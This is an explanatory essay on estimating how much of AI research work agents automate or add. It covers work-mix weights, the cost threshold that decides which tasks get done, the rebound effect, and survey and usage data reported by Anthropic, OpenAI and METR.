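# Historical work-mix weights when cheap AI labor changes which tasks get done

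## How records of past work become weights

AI agents now do part of the work of building new AI systems, and several research groups are trying to estimate how large that part could become. An agent is a program that gives a language model some working memory and tools, such as a code editor or a terminal, so it can do jobs that take many steps. One method is to have agents attempt real jobs from a lab's records and average their scores, weighting each kind of work by the share of time engineers spent on it. These shares are historical weights. They are appealing because they replace guesses about what matters with evidence of what people did. Their weakness is that they reflect work done at the price of human labor, and agents may soon do much of that work for far less.

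### What the records contain

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and studies the result, often after spending a long time finding out why the code does not work. Their other duties are mainly talking to colleagues and reading other people's research. Six of the eight stressed that planning is extremely important, though it seems to take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a great deal of time.

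Ablations are a common type of experiment in this field. An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Suppose a team makes five changes to its training method at once and the model improves. To learn which changes helped, the team can train the model five more times, leaving out a different change each time. Ablations are often dull to set up, and each one takes computing time, but without them the team may keep a useless change for years.

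Much of this activity leaves written records. Engineers file tickets, which are short entries in a tracking system describing a bug to fix or a feature to add. They submit code changes for colleagues to review, and the machines that run their experiments keep logs. A work item is one piece of real work from these records, whether a ticket, a code change or an experiment. Work items make good tests for agents because a person has already done them, so there is a human result to compare against and usually some indication of how long the work took.

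Organizations can run such tests on their own work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, describes tests of six models on real tasks from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Why the scores need weights

A model's score on one type of task doesn't show how much of the job that task makes up. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But a lab whose staff rarely reproduce published papers would save few hours from this progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current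 benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide little information about other stages of research, such as choosing which ideas to test.

Owen's interviews show how much the mix of work matters. He asked researchers how an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments on its own would affect them. The example task was to replace the attention mechanism in an existing model (the part that relates each word to the others) with a "sparse" version that needs less compute, then retrain and evaluate the model. One participant, who had recently spent at least a month on different versions of sparse attention, said such an agent would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five of the eight were broadly optimistic and three leaned the other way. They were all judging the same hypothetical agent, but they disagreed in good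 part because they had different views of how much of their own work resembled the example.

Economists faced this problem long before it was raised about AI labs. Their standard resource is O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks and skills. The National Center for O*NET Development's *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* reviewed 19 studies and found that most first assess AI on separate tasks, skills or job advertisements, then combine the results into a figure for the whole occupation. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic similarly estimated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them.

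### The weighted average

For an AI lab the calculation goes as follows. An analyst sorts a year of work items into kinds and adds up the engineer hours in each. Dividing the hours in one kind by the total gives its work-mix weight, w. The analyst then has agents attempt a sample of items from each kind and records the fraction of that work they can do, a. The automated share is the sum of the products:

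A = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Here i indexes the kinds of work, and the weights add up to 1. A small lab, for example, has recorded 1,000 hours of human work. The lab and its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Kind of work | Past human hours | Weight (w) | Fraction agents can do (a) | Contribution (w × a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core training and serving code | 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
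| Ablations | 300 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Tests and tools | 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Deciding and reviewing | 200 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.00 | | 0.33 |

"Serving" code is the software that delivers a finished model to its users. With historical weights, the automated share of this lab is 33%, because agents could have covered 330 of the 1,000 hours that people worked. The zero for deciding and reviewing is a plausible simplification. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write.

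This result depends heavily on the weights. A simple average of the four scores would be about 39%, because it would count tests and tools, where agents do best, as heavily as core code, which takes four times as many hours. A benchmark containing only tests and tools would give 80%. The weights also determine how much any future improvement raises the total. If agents could do 35% of core code instead of 25%, the automated share would rise by four percentage points, while the same improvement on tests and tools would add only one. If agents could do everything except deciding and reviewing, the share would reach only 80%.

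The sum is a share of hours only if each a is also a fraction of hours. A fraction of items can be very different. If nine of ten tickets need one hour each and the tenth needs 31 hours, an agent that completes the nine short ones has done 90% of the tickets but only 9 of the 40 hours, or about 23%. Long items tend to be harder for agents, so an analyst who counts items and then applies hour-based weights will probably overstate the automated share.

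### Where the hours come from

Good data on hours is scarce. Owen's participants estimated from memory how much of their time an agent might save, estimates that Owen calls approximate and speculative. He suggests measuring time use directly, for example through screen recording. Chan and colleagues propose software that automatically tracks how researchers divide their time among activities, but note that someone would still have to build it and address privacy concerns.

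Another option is to have a model estimate human-equivalent hours, the hours a skilled person would need for a piece of work, whoever does it. A time log gives a fair approximation for past human work, but there is no such log for work an agent did, and the agent's running time is a poor substitute. Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how long people would need for tasks Claude had handled, and reported promising accuracy on a set of software engineering tasks, both against human estimates and against tracked time. That is encouraging for tickets and code changes, but it is less clear that the estimates would be as accurate for an open-ended research problem, where even the person doing the work may have little idea how long it will take.

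The analyst also needs a list of the kinds of work. O*NET is too coarse, since its closest match to an AI researcher has entries as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Epoch rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It suggests that one could track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated over time. Without hours attached, that fraction gives every task equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the list divides each activity. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now publishes a figure for how much of its own AI research and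 development is done by AI.

### What the records leave out

Some work leaves little record. One of Owen's participants said that much of their job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention. Six participants described communication as important, and most of it was informal. Records of such work can also decline for reasons that have little to do with how much of it there is. OpenAI reports that posts in one of its main internal help channels have declined in 2026, and colleagues there say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. An analyst who counted help requests might conclude that the infrastructure had become more reliable, when researchers had started asking an agent instead. Better time tracking would close most of these gaps, because people did spend time on the work.

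Better tracking cannot capture work that nobody spent time on. Every lab has tasks that might have been useful but did not seem worth an engineer's afternoon. A few of these are recorded. Tracking systems normally keep tickets that a manager declines, so an analyst can at least count them. Missing tests are harder to find, although an analyst can look for code that no test covers. There is no record of an experiment that nobody proposed because everyone knew no one was free to run it.

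The formula treats all of these the same way. A declined ticket has zero hours, so its weight is zero and it adds nothing to the automated share, even if agents could do it perfectly. If the example lab never repeated its experiments to check whether a result was due to luck, its automated share would still be 33% even if agents could do 90% of that checking.

The omission also affects the scores. The 300 hours of ablations in the table include only those that researchers chose to run, and the score of 0.5 describes how agents do on those. The skipped ablations may be easier for agents, if most are routine variations on an existing experiment, or harder, if researchers avoided them because the setup was awkward. A sample of past work cannot show which, because it contains none of the skipped ablations.

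SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, shows the same limitation especially clearly. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million, or roughly $700 a job. The benchmark weights jobs by price instead of hours, so a model's score is the share of the money it would have earned. The models of the time failed most of the jobs. That result is now badly out of date, but the way the jobs were selected still limits the benchmark. It includes only jobs that a client wanted done enough to pay a freelancer's fee. Clients had little reason to post problems worth less than the fee, so the set leaves those out, even though the same clients might give them to an agent that charges a dollar.

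The 33% still correctly answers a question about the past, which is how much of people's work agents could have done. Owen also takes existing work as the baseline when he asks when AI could automate half of the researcher hours that go into developing a frontier language model "today". The 33% becomes misleading when a reader takes it as a forecast. One commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AIs changes what work a company does. "Useless" seems too strong, since a lab needs some stable body of work to test whether this year's agents are better than last year's. But the underlying point is hard to dispute, and those who build these measures make it themselves. Chan and colleagues expect that the tasks involved in AI research could change, with people perhaps moving toward checking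 that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. Epoch warns that a task list based on current human workflows could completely miss the important work if future systems make progress in some other way. It adds that some present tasks might disappear, since AIs with other ways of communicating may not need to write each other summary memos.

It is unclear whether the example lab's 33% also applies to the work that agents will do once their labor is cheap and the lab can afford the experiments, tools and tests it used to skip.

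## How the cost of labor decides which tasks get done

Many useful tasks are missing from a lab's records because doing them by hand would have cost too much. A simple model of how a lab chooses its tasks predicts which of these will get done once agents are cheap. The prices and hours for the example lab are imaginary.

### The cost threshold

Let V be the value of a finished task to the lab, in dollars. For an experiment, this is the value the lab expects before it knows the result. Let L be the cost of the labor and K the cost of any compute the task itself needs, such as the chips for a training run. A lab that spends its money sensibly has a person do the task if

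V > L + K

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, the value a task must exceed to be worth doing. Both parts of the threshold matter in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, likewise counts labor and experimental compute together when it puts a money value on research tasks (METR 2026).

Suppose an ablation would be worth $700 to the example lab. An engineer would need nine hours to set it up and interpret it, which would cost $900 at $100 an hour, and the training run would use $400 of compute. The total cost would be $1,300, so the lab reasonably decides not to run the ablation, even though it would be useful.

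A lab makes thousands of these decisions, and its records include only the tasks whose value met the human cost threshold. An ablation of this type is recorded if it is worth $1,500 but not if it is worth $1,200, and the experiment logs alone don't reveal whether the lab skipped two such ablations or two thousand. The threshold varies between kinds of work. A fix that takes one hour and no compute only has to be worth $100, so the records include quick fixes that are worth much less than any of the long projects.

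In practice the cutoff is blurred, because engineers have to guess V in advance and do some tasks because they enjoy them. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) notes that people divide their time according to how much they believe AI speeds up each task, which may differ from the actual speedup, and that they sometimes choose a task for what they will learn from it. The records therefore include some work below the cutoff and omit some above it. The general tendency should still hold for tasks that take an engineer days.

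Economists face a version of this problem with new products. Statisticians measure the change in the cost of living since last year by comparing prices in the two years, but a product that first went on sale this year has no earlier price. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the usual solution to John Hicks, who in 1940 proposed using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product, which economists call the reservation price. The lab's reservation price for the ablation is V, because it would run the ablation if the total cost were below $700 but not if it were higher.

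Reservation prices are hard to estimate even for ordinary goods. Diewert and Feenstra had a grocery store's sales data for frozen juice, but their estimates of the benefit of new varieties still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Labs rarely have comparable data for ablations. A lab may know that nobody ran an ablation that would have cost $1,300, which suggests that it was worth less than that, but not how much less.

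### When an agent does the work

An agent changes the calculation in two ways. It replaces most of the labor with a smaller bill, and it may fail. Let G be the cost of running the agent, H the cost of the human time spent instructing it and checking its work, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the lab should give the task to the agent if

pV > G + H + K

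For the $700 ablation, suppose the agent costs $40 to run and 45 minutes of an engineer's checking costs $75. The training run still costs $400, so the total is $515. With an 80% chance of success, the expected value is $560. The lab comes out $45 ahead on average, so it runs the ablation. This is a revived task, meaning one the lab skipped when it had to pay for human labor but does now that an agent costs less.

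Dividing both sides by p gives the agent's cost threshold, which here is $515 / 0.8, or about $644. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models. It divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer, then compares that with the cost of hiring an expert. If the model never succeeds, the expected cost is infinite, however cheap each attempt is.

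Their test questions have known answers, so they can leave out human checking, but a lab usually can't. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, adds about 28 cents to the cost of every attempt for 20 seconds of inspection at $50 an hour. It also allows at most four attempts, on the grounds that real users stop trying. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which may overstate how often retries succeed on research code. An agent that fails because it misunderstands an awkward part of the system may well misunderstand it again.

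The gap between $40 and $900 is large but not absurd. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two different models cost $0.94 and $2.39, which is 96% and 90% less. The reduction in the example is also 96%, before counting the cost of checking the work. But those models are long out of date, and the costs of a research task that keeps an agent busy for hours may differ from those of a small office job.

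Human labor can still make up most of a project's cost after AI reduces the hours needed. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) estimates that the project it describes would have taken 329 hours without AI. With AI, it took 35.2 hours of human effort, valued at $235, plus $69 for tools. Human time was 77% of the cost even at a rate of less than $7 an hour. At $100 an hour, it would have been 98%.

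The same team first estimated the AI cost by multiplying the amount of text the agent processed by published prices. It had to correct this estimate because it paid a flat subscription. For the threshold, G should be the amount one more task adds to the bill, which under a flat subscription may be zero until the lab reaches a usage limit.

### When compute is the main cost

Now suppose the ablation needs a larger training run, with $4,000 of compute, and nothing else changes.

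| | $400 of compute | $4,000 of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost by hand | $1,300 | $4,900 |
| Cost of one agent attempt | $515 | $4,115 |
| Reduction in cost | 60% | 16% |
| Agent's threshold at p = 0.8 | $644 | $5,144 |

The agent saves $785 in both cases, but with the larger run this is only 16% of the total, so cheap labor hardly matters there. Once failures count, the agent's threshold is higher than the $4,900 threshold for a person, because one in five of the agent's attempts fails and wastes a $4,000 run. This comparison somewhat favors the engineer, since it assumes that the engineer never fails. If the engineer failed one time in twenty, the two thresholds would be almost equal.

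The lab can avoid much of this waste by checking the agent's setup before starting the run. If that check catches every failure, the lab pays for compute only on successful attempts, and the threshold becomes K + (G + H)/p, which is $4,144 for the larger run and $544 for the smaller one. For expensive experiments, checking before the run can therefore matter more than raising p by a few points. But a better agent can't bring the threshold below the cost of the compute, so an ablation worth $700 that needs a $4,000 run still won't get done.

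Cheaper or more plentiful compute lowers both thresholds, which makes it harder to tell why a lab is running more experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI says the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent and more available compute. Some of the extra experiments would probably have happened without agents.

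### Which work returns first

Revived tasks are those whose value lies between the agent's threshold and the human one. Subtracting the first from the second gives the width of this band:

L − (G + H)/p − K(1 − p)/p

Using an agent lowers the value a task needs to be worth doing by the labor cost saved, minus the cost of running and checking the agent (adjusted for failures), minus the cost of compute wasted on failures. For the small ablation, the reduction is $656, so ablations with the same costs become worth doing again if their value is between $644 and $1,300. This range is wide when a task needs much labor and little compute. If the ablation's other figures stay the same, the range shrinks to zero once the training run costs $3,025.

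The number of revived tasks depends on how many declined tasks fall inside the band, and a narrow band could contain more than a wide one. The band may contain many small jobs in particular, because a person needs time to get started on even a trivial one. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) makes this point about freelance work, where a client has to explain the background to each new worker, and predicts that cheap agents will make "micro-tasks" feasible, such as writing a single program. Inside a lab, an engineer returning to a piece of code after a year similarly needs time to relearn it.

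Because of the threshold, work can also return suddenly after a long decline in costs. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report that one of them began building personal apps with an agent only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make the apps worth building. A lab that saw no new work after one fall in the price of agents could therefore still see some after the next.

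Estimates of cheap labor most often go wrong in how they account for checking. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from OpenAI, compares a model's raw speed with its speed once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. OpenAI had announced that frontier models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and redoing included, the speedup for GPT-5, a leading model at the time, was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output had been perfect. *GDPval* leaves out the time it takes to review a human professional's work, whereas H should strictly include only the checking that an agent's work needs beyond what a colleague's would.

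Better models reduce checking time less than one might expect. Lijo treats checking as a search in which a reviewer is equally likely to find an existing error in each minute of looking. A sensible reviewer looks longer when errors are more common or do more damage. As long as checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold drop in the error rate saves only about 2.3 times the average time needed to find an error. If that average is five minutes, the saving is less than twelve minutes. Moving from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking as moving from 99% to 99.9%. The exact figures depend on the assumed search process, but work with a quick, reliable check will probably return well before work that someone has to read closely. For example, a speed improvement that an automatic timer can confirm is likely to return before a long analysis of why a model behaves oddly.

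*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents for professional tasks, also cites a finding that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard. Long tasks add supervision while the agent is working. Fortune (2026) reports that in over half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded at a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. An analyst who counts only the final review would set H too low for these tasks.

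Upkeep also affects which tasks are worth doing. A tool has to keep working as the code around it changes, whereas an ablation is finished once someone has read the result. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, include operation and long-term responsibility in the cost of a software change, and warn that the cost of generating code is falling faster than these later costs. A small tool that an agent can write for $20 is still not worth building if an engineer must spend an hour on it every month. One-off experiments with small training runs may therefore return to the work mix sooner than tools that take the same effort to create.

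### Three ways that work expands

In the model so far, a lab either does each task or skips it. The total amount of work can grow in three ways, and each affects the historical record differently.

The simplest case is work that nobody did before. For example, a lab might build a page that compares all its past experiments, which no engineer ever had time to make. METR (2026) noticed its own staff using agents to build nice-to-have tools they would otherwise have skipped. An entirely new kind of work has a historical weight of zero.

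A lab can also do more of a task it already does. Suppose it could write six tests for one part of its code, worth $160, $110, $70, $45, $30 and $10. The value falls because engineers would write the most important tests first. If each test takes an hour and costs $100, they write two. If an agent's threshold is $25, the lab gets five. Tests already have some weight in the records, but that weight reflects only the two most valuable ones. Researchers also repeat a training run with several seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, to see whether a result was luck. Starting another seed, however, often takes only a few minutes of labor, so the main cost is compute. Agents will add seeds mainly where launching the runs and collecting the results is tedious.

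Finally, a lab can do an old task in a different way. If a model gets worse after a week in which engineers made ten code changes, an engineer working by hand might spend five hours reading the changes and then test the two that look most suspicious. With cheap agents, the lab could test all ten, provided each test is short. Finding the cause was worth doing in either case, so the task already appears in the records, but as reading and judgment, while the new version is a set of small experiments. An agent's score on the old version might not be good evidence of how well it would do on the new one.

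*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Microsoft developers, divides the changes along similar lines but draws the boundaries differently. It puts greater volume in the same category as doing familiar work faster. Another category combines work that developers lacked the skills for with work that was not worth the effort. The threshold model can treat both as a high L, because an engineer without the right skills would first have to spend time learning them. The remaining category, which covers work such as directing agents and writing down the standards they should follow, fits the model less well. This work had little or no purpose before agents existed, so labor cost was not what kept people from doing it. People also do much of it themselves.

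The idea that making an input cheaper can increase its use is much older than AI. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. Economists now use the term "rebound effect" for the increase in use that follows a gain in efficiency and cancels some of the expected saving. Jevons made the stronger claim that the extra use could exceed the saving.

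Suppose the example lab runs 100 small ablations a year by hand, which takes 900 hours of engineers' time. Agents reduce the human time to 45 minutes per ablation, so the same 100 would take 75 hours, saving 825. If the lab responds by running 300, people spend 225 hours on them and the saving falls to 675 hours, so the rebound cancels 18% of the expected saving. People would spend more time on ablations than before only if the lab ran more than 1,200 a year, which is the kind of increase Jevons claimed for coal.

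Compute spending, by contrast, rises from $40,000 to $120,000 when the lab triples the number of ablations, because agents have not made the training runs any cheaper. The work also triples in human-equivalent hours, from 900 to 2,700, even though the lab logs only a quarter as many hours as before. But a lab with few worthwhile ablations waiting would run about as many as before and save the time.

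### When an hour is worth more than its salary

The $100 an hour in these examples is what the lab pays. If the number of engineers is fixed, what the lab gives up by using an hour is the value of the best other work they could have done in it. Cunningham and Whitfill model time this way, with a person who divides a limited amount of it among tasks to get the most value.

Suppose an extra hour on the lab's best unfinished project would be worth $200. Doing the small ablation by hand then effectively costs $1,800 of labor and $400 of compute, so the human threshold is $2,200 instead of $1,300. The lowest task value in the records is therefore much higher than a threshold based on payroll, and the records leave out many tasks that were worth more than they would have cost in wages and compute.

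Checking also becomes more expensive. The engineer's 45 minutes now cost $150, which raises the cost of an agent attempt to $590 and its threshold to about $738. The $700 ablation earlier seemed worth running, but now the lab would run it only if an engineer's hour were worth less than $160.

A shortage of engineers therefore widens the band of revived tasks and moves it upward. An analyst who uses salaries would predict that too many marginal tasks return and would miss some of the more valuable ones. The correct hourly figure may change as agents free some of people's time and reviewing takes up some of it, and a shortage of compute could raise K in the same way.

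### When a failed attempt does harm

The model has also assumed that a failed attempt is worth zero. Some failures are worse than that. An agent might make a mistake in the ablation that makes a useless change look helpful, and the lab might then build on that change for months. If e is the chance that such an error gets past the check, and D is the damage it does, the rule becomes

pV − eD > G + H + K

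At the original $100 an hour, the ablation had a margin of $45. If a misleading result would cost the lab $2,000, a 3% chance of missing one adds an expected loss of $60. This raises the threshold to $719, so the lab should skip the ablation again. Many revived tasks will be similarly sensitive to small added costs, because their value is just above the agent's threshold.

More checking would reduce e, but it would also raise H. A lab that overestimates its agents may check too little and believe it has saved money. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. The experiment used one model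 with explicit costs, so it doesn't show how human engineers would behave.

To judge how much checking a task needs, a lab has to know from experience how often agents get it wrong. In an example where a missed error loses the lab ten hours, Lijo finds that checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is this reliable would take 352 checked drafts of the same kind with no errors. A lab may have that many ordinary bug fixes to test an agent on, but it will seldom have that many examples of work it has always skipped. Its estimates of p and e will therefore often be weakest for the tasks that cheap agents make worth doing.

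## What work agents have added

Added work is work that would not have happened without agents. Measuring it requires counting what people and agents did and judging what would have happened without agents. Anthropic asked its own staff to make that judgment in 2025, and their answers are probably the most direct public evidence from an AI lab. OpenAI's usage data, an experiment by METR and studies of public code provide partial checks.

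### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what percentage of a person's current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", and explained that this meant "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". Respondents chose one of five 20-point bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Read strictly, the question excludes work a colleague would have done and work that Claude only made happen sooner.

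Some of the work people described may not pass this test. One back-end engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface. Anthropic connects the 27% with examples like this, of people working outside their expertise. But if a front-end engineer would otherwise have built the interface, Claude changed who did the work without adding to the total.

Staff also mentioned better examples of added work, including interactive dashboards, tests and documentation that were useful but tedious to write, and exploratory work that would have cost too much by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. The lab presumably wanted that problem solved anyway, so this looks more like an old task done in a new way than a new task.

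Staff also said they were fixing more "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave alone. Anthropic sorted the transcripts with an automated tool, which put 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in this category. They ranged from terminal shortcuts to restructured code and tools for visualizing performance. The 8.6% can't be used to check the 27%, because papercuts are only one type of added work and engineers would eventually have fixed some of them by hand. The 8.6% is also a share of tasks, and papercuts probably make up a smaller share of hours, since many of the fixes are small.

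The transcripts contain one sign of added experiments. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used Claude Code mainly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and Anthropic says that much of this was running extra experiments. Across the company, building new features rose from 14.3% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 36.9% in August. However, Anthropic's sampling shows only each task's share of use, so this rise doesn't show that engineers built more features in total.

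### From 27% to 16% of all work

The 27% covers only work that involved Claude. Respondents said on average that Claude was involved in 59% of their work, which gives a rough estimate for the whole:

0.27 × 0.59 ≈ 0.16

On this estimate, about 16% of all work was added. If staff also kept doing everything they would have done without Claude, the total was about 19% larger than it would otherwise have been (16 / 84).

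Multiplying two averages can give a different result from averaging the products. Suppose one employee uses Claude for 90% of their work, and 40% of that is added, while a colleague uses it for 30%, and 10% of that is added. The averages, 60% and 25%, multiply to 15%. But added work makes up 36% of the first employee's job and 3% of the colleague's, or 19.5% on average. If heavy users of Claude also report a larger share of added work, which seems likely, 16% is too low.

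The answer bands add more uncertainty. Averaging them requires assigning a number to each band, usually its midpoint. An employee who thought none of their work with Claude was new would then count as 10%. If Anthropic used midpoints, each average could be up to ten points off in either direction, and the product could range from 8% (17% of 49%) to 26% (37% of 69%). Errors that large are unlikely because almost everyone would have to be at the same end of their band. But "none" is a natural answer to the question about added work, so the bands may have raised the 27% somewhat.

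A more serious problem is that the questionnaire doesn't define "work". Some respondents may have thought of hours, and others of tasks or output. Suppose they all meant their own hours. Out of 100 hours, an employee then spends 41 without Claude, 43 on old work with Claude and 16 on added work. Suppose also, for illustration, that Claude makes the old work twice as fast and the added work five times as fast. Without Claude, the three kinds of work would take 41, 86 and 80 hours. Added work would then be 39% of the total, though it takes only 16% of the employee's time.

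The sample probably favors enthusiasts. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts in internal chat channels, and the other 64 replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Their answers were not anonymous, and they were judging their employer's product. Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are far weaker than today's. The 16% is therefore more useful as evidence that added work was already substantial in 2025 than as an estimate of how much there is now.

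### Added work and faster work

Agents can increase output without adding new kinds of work, by letting people finish their old tasks sooner and do more of them. Anthropic's staff mostly reported spending slightly less time on each category of task while producing considerably more. A time log would record the small drop in hours but not the increase in output.

Suppose the example lab used to spend 100 hours a year on tests and tools. With agents it spends 80, and each hour accomplishes four times as much, so the lab now does 320 human-equivalent hours of this work. The original work would take 25 of the 80 hours, and the other 55 go to 220 human-equivalent hours of added work. The growth factor, which is how many times larger a kind of work becomes in human-equivalent hours, is 3.2, even though the logged hours fell by a fifth. An analyst needs both the hours and the speedup to calculate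 it, and the survey provides only rough categories for either.

*When AI builds itself* describes an unusually large case of added work at Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 8,000 human-equivalent hours, or about ten hours per fix. Anthropic lists this among the work that would not have happened otherwise, which is plausible, since few managers would assign an engineer to one class of errors for four years. A time log would include only the hours someone spent supervising the project, not the 8,000 human-equivalent hours.

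Most of the large figures from labs combine old work done faster with added work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That increase includes both, but agents may also write more lines to do the same thing. Kwa (2026), a note on what the eightfold increase implies about researchers' productivity, uses data from an early 2025 experiment in which ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for the central estimate would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two, because code per person kept rising quickly after AI was already writing most of it.

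After that correction, the remainder still combines faster work with added work. Kwa lists some of the additions at METR, where staff have used agents to build a diagram of a project's task dependencies and a web page for following long agent runs. In one case they redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa calls such code "barely useful", but it counts toward the total just as a core feature does.

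A carefully worded survey question can separate the effects better than a count of code. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times what they would have produced without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The wording excludes projects that exist only because of Claude, but not extra tests or experiments within an existing project, so the fourfold figure could still include some added work.

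Without such a restriction, a small amount of added work can produce a very large apparent speedup. METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the other 90% of the week, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without AI. That looks like a speedup of almost four times, although none of the academic's old work has become faster.

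Surveys outside the labs also find a lot of new activity. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that among Claude users who explicitly mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% described a wider scope, such as tasks they couldn't do before, and 40% described greater speed. Anthropic used Claude to infer these categories from open-ended answers. The respondents had personal accounts, so their answers are a poor guide to what happens inside a lab. A wider scope also includes tasks that are new only to the respondent, which may not be added work. Someone who builds a website with Claude might otherwise have paid a freelancer to build it.

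### What OpenAI's researchers use agents for

Usage data doesn't rely on people's memory. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text that its researchers' coding agents produced in 2026. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was the largest in January. OpenAI reports notable increases in other categories too, especially technical help and monitoring training runs.

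A category can grow because agents take over work people used to do or because they do new work. Technical help seems to be at least partly work people used to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Monitoring is harder to judge. Engineers have always watched important runs, but agents can also watch minor runs overnight, which nobody would have stayed up to do. The amount of text agents write is a poor measure of either kind of work, since an agent that reports on a healthy run every few minutes may write a lot while saving people little effort.

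In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This figure is closer to a count of added work, but the company's growing supply of compute may account for part of the increase. The average could also fall while the total number of experiments rises, if agents help people who had never run experiments to run one or two.

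Knowing the size of the experiments would help separate the effects of agents from those of compute. Cheap labor mainly brings back experiments that need little compute, so if agents were the main cause of the increase, most of the extra experiments should be small. A simple count can't show whether they are, because it counts a ten-minute ablation the same as a week-long training run.

In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline, and researchers reported finding other uses for the compute. This quick reallocation is some indirect evidence that many experiments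 were waiting for chips, at least by then. The restrictions also make the August record harder to interpret, because if some of the work moved to smaller models, the same compute would have allowed more runs even if the agents had not changed.

### What METR's developers chose to work on

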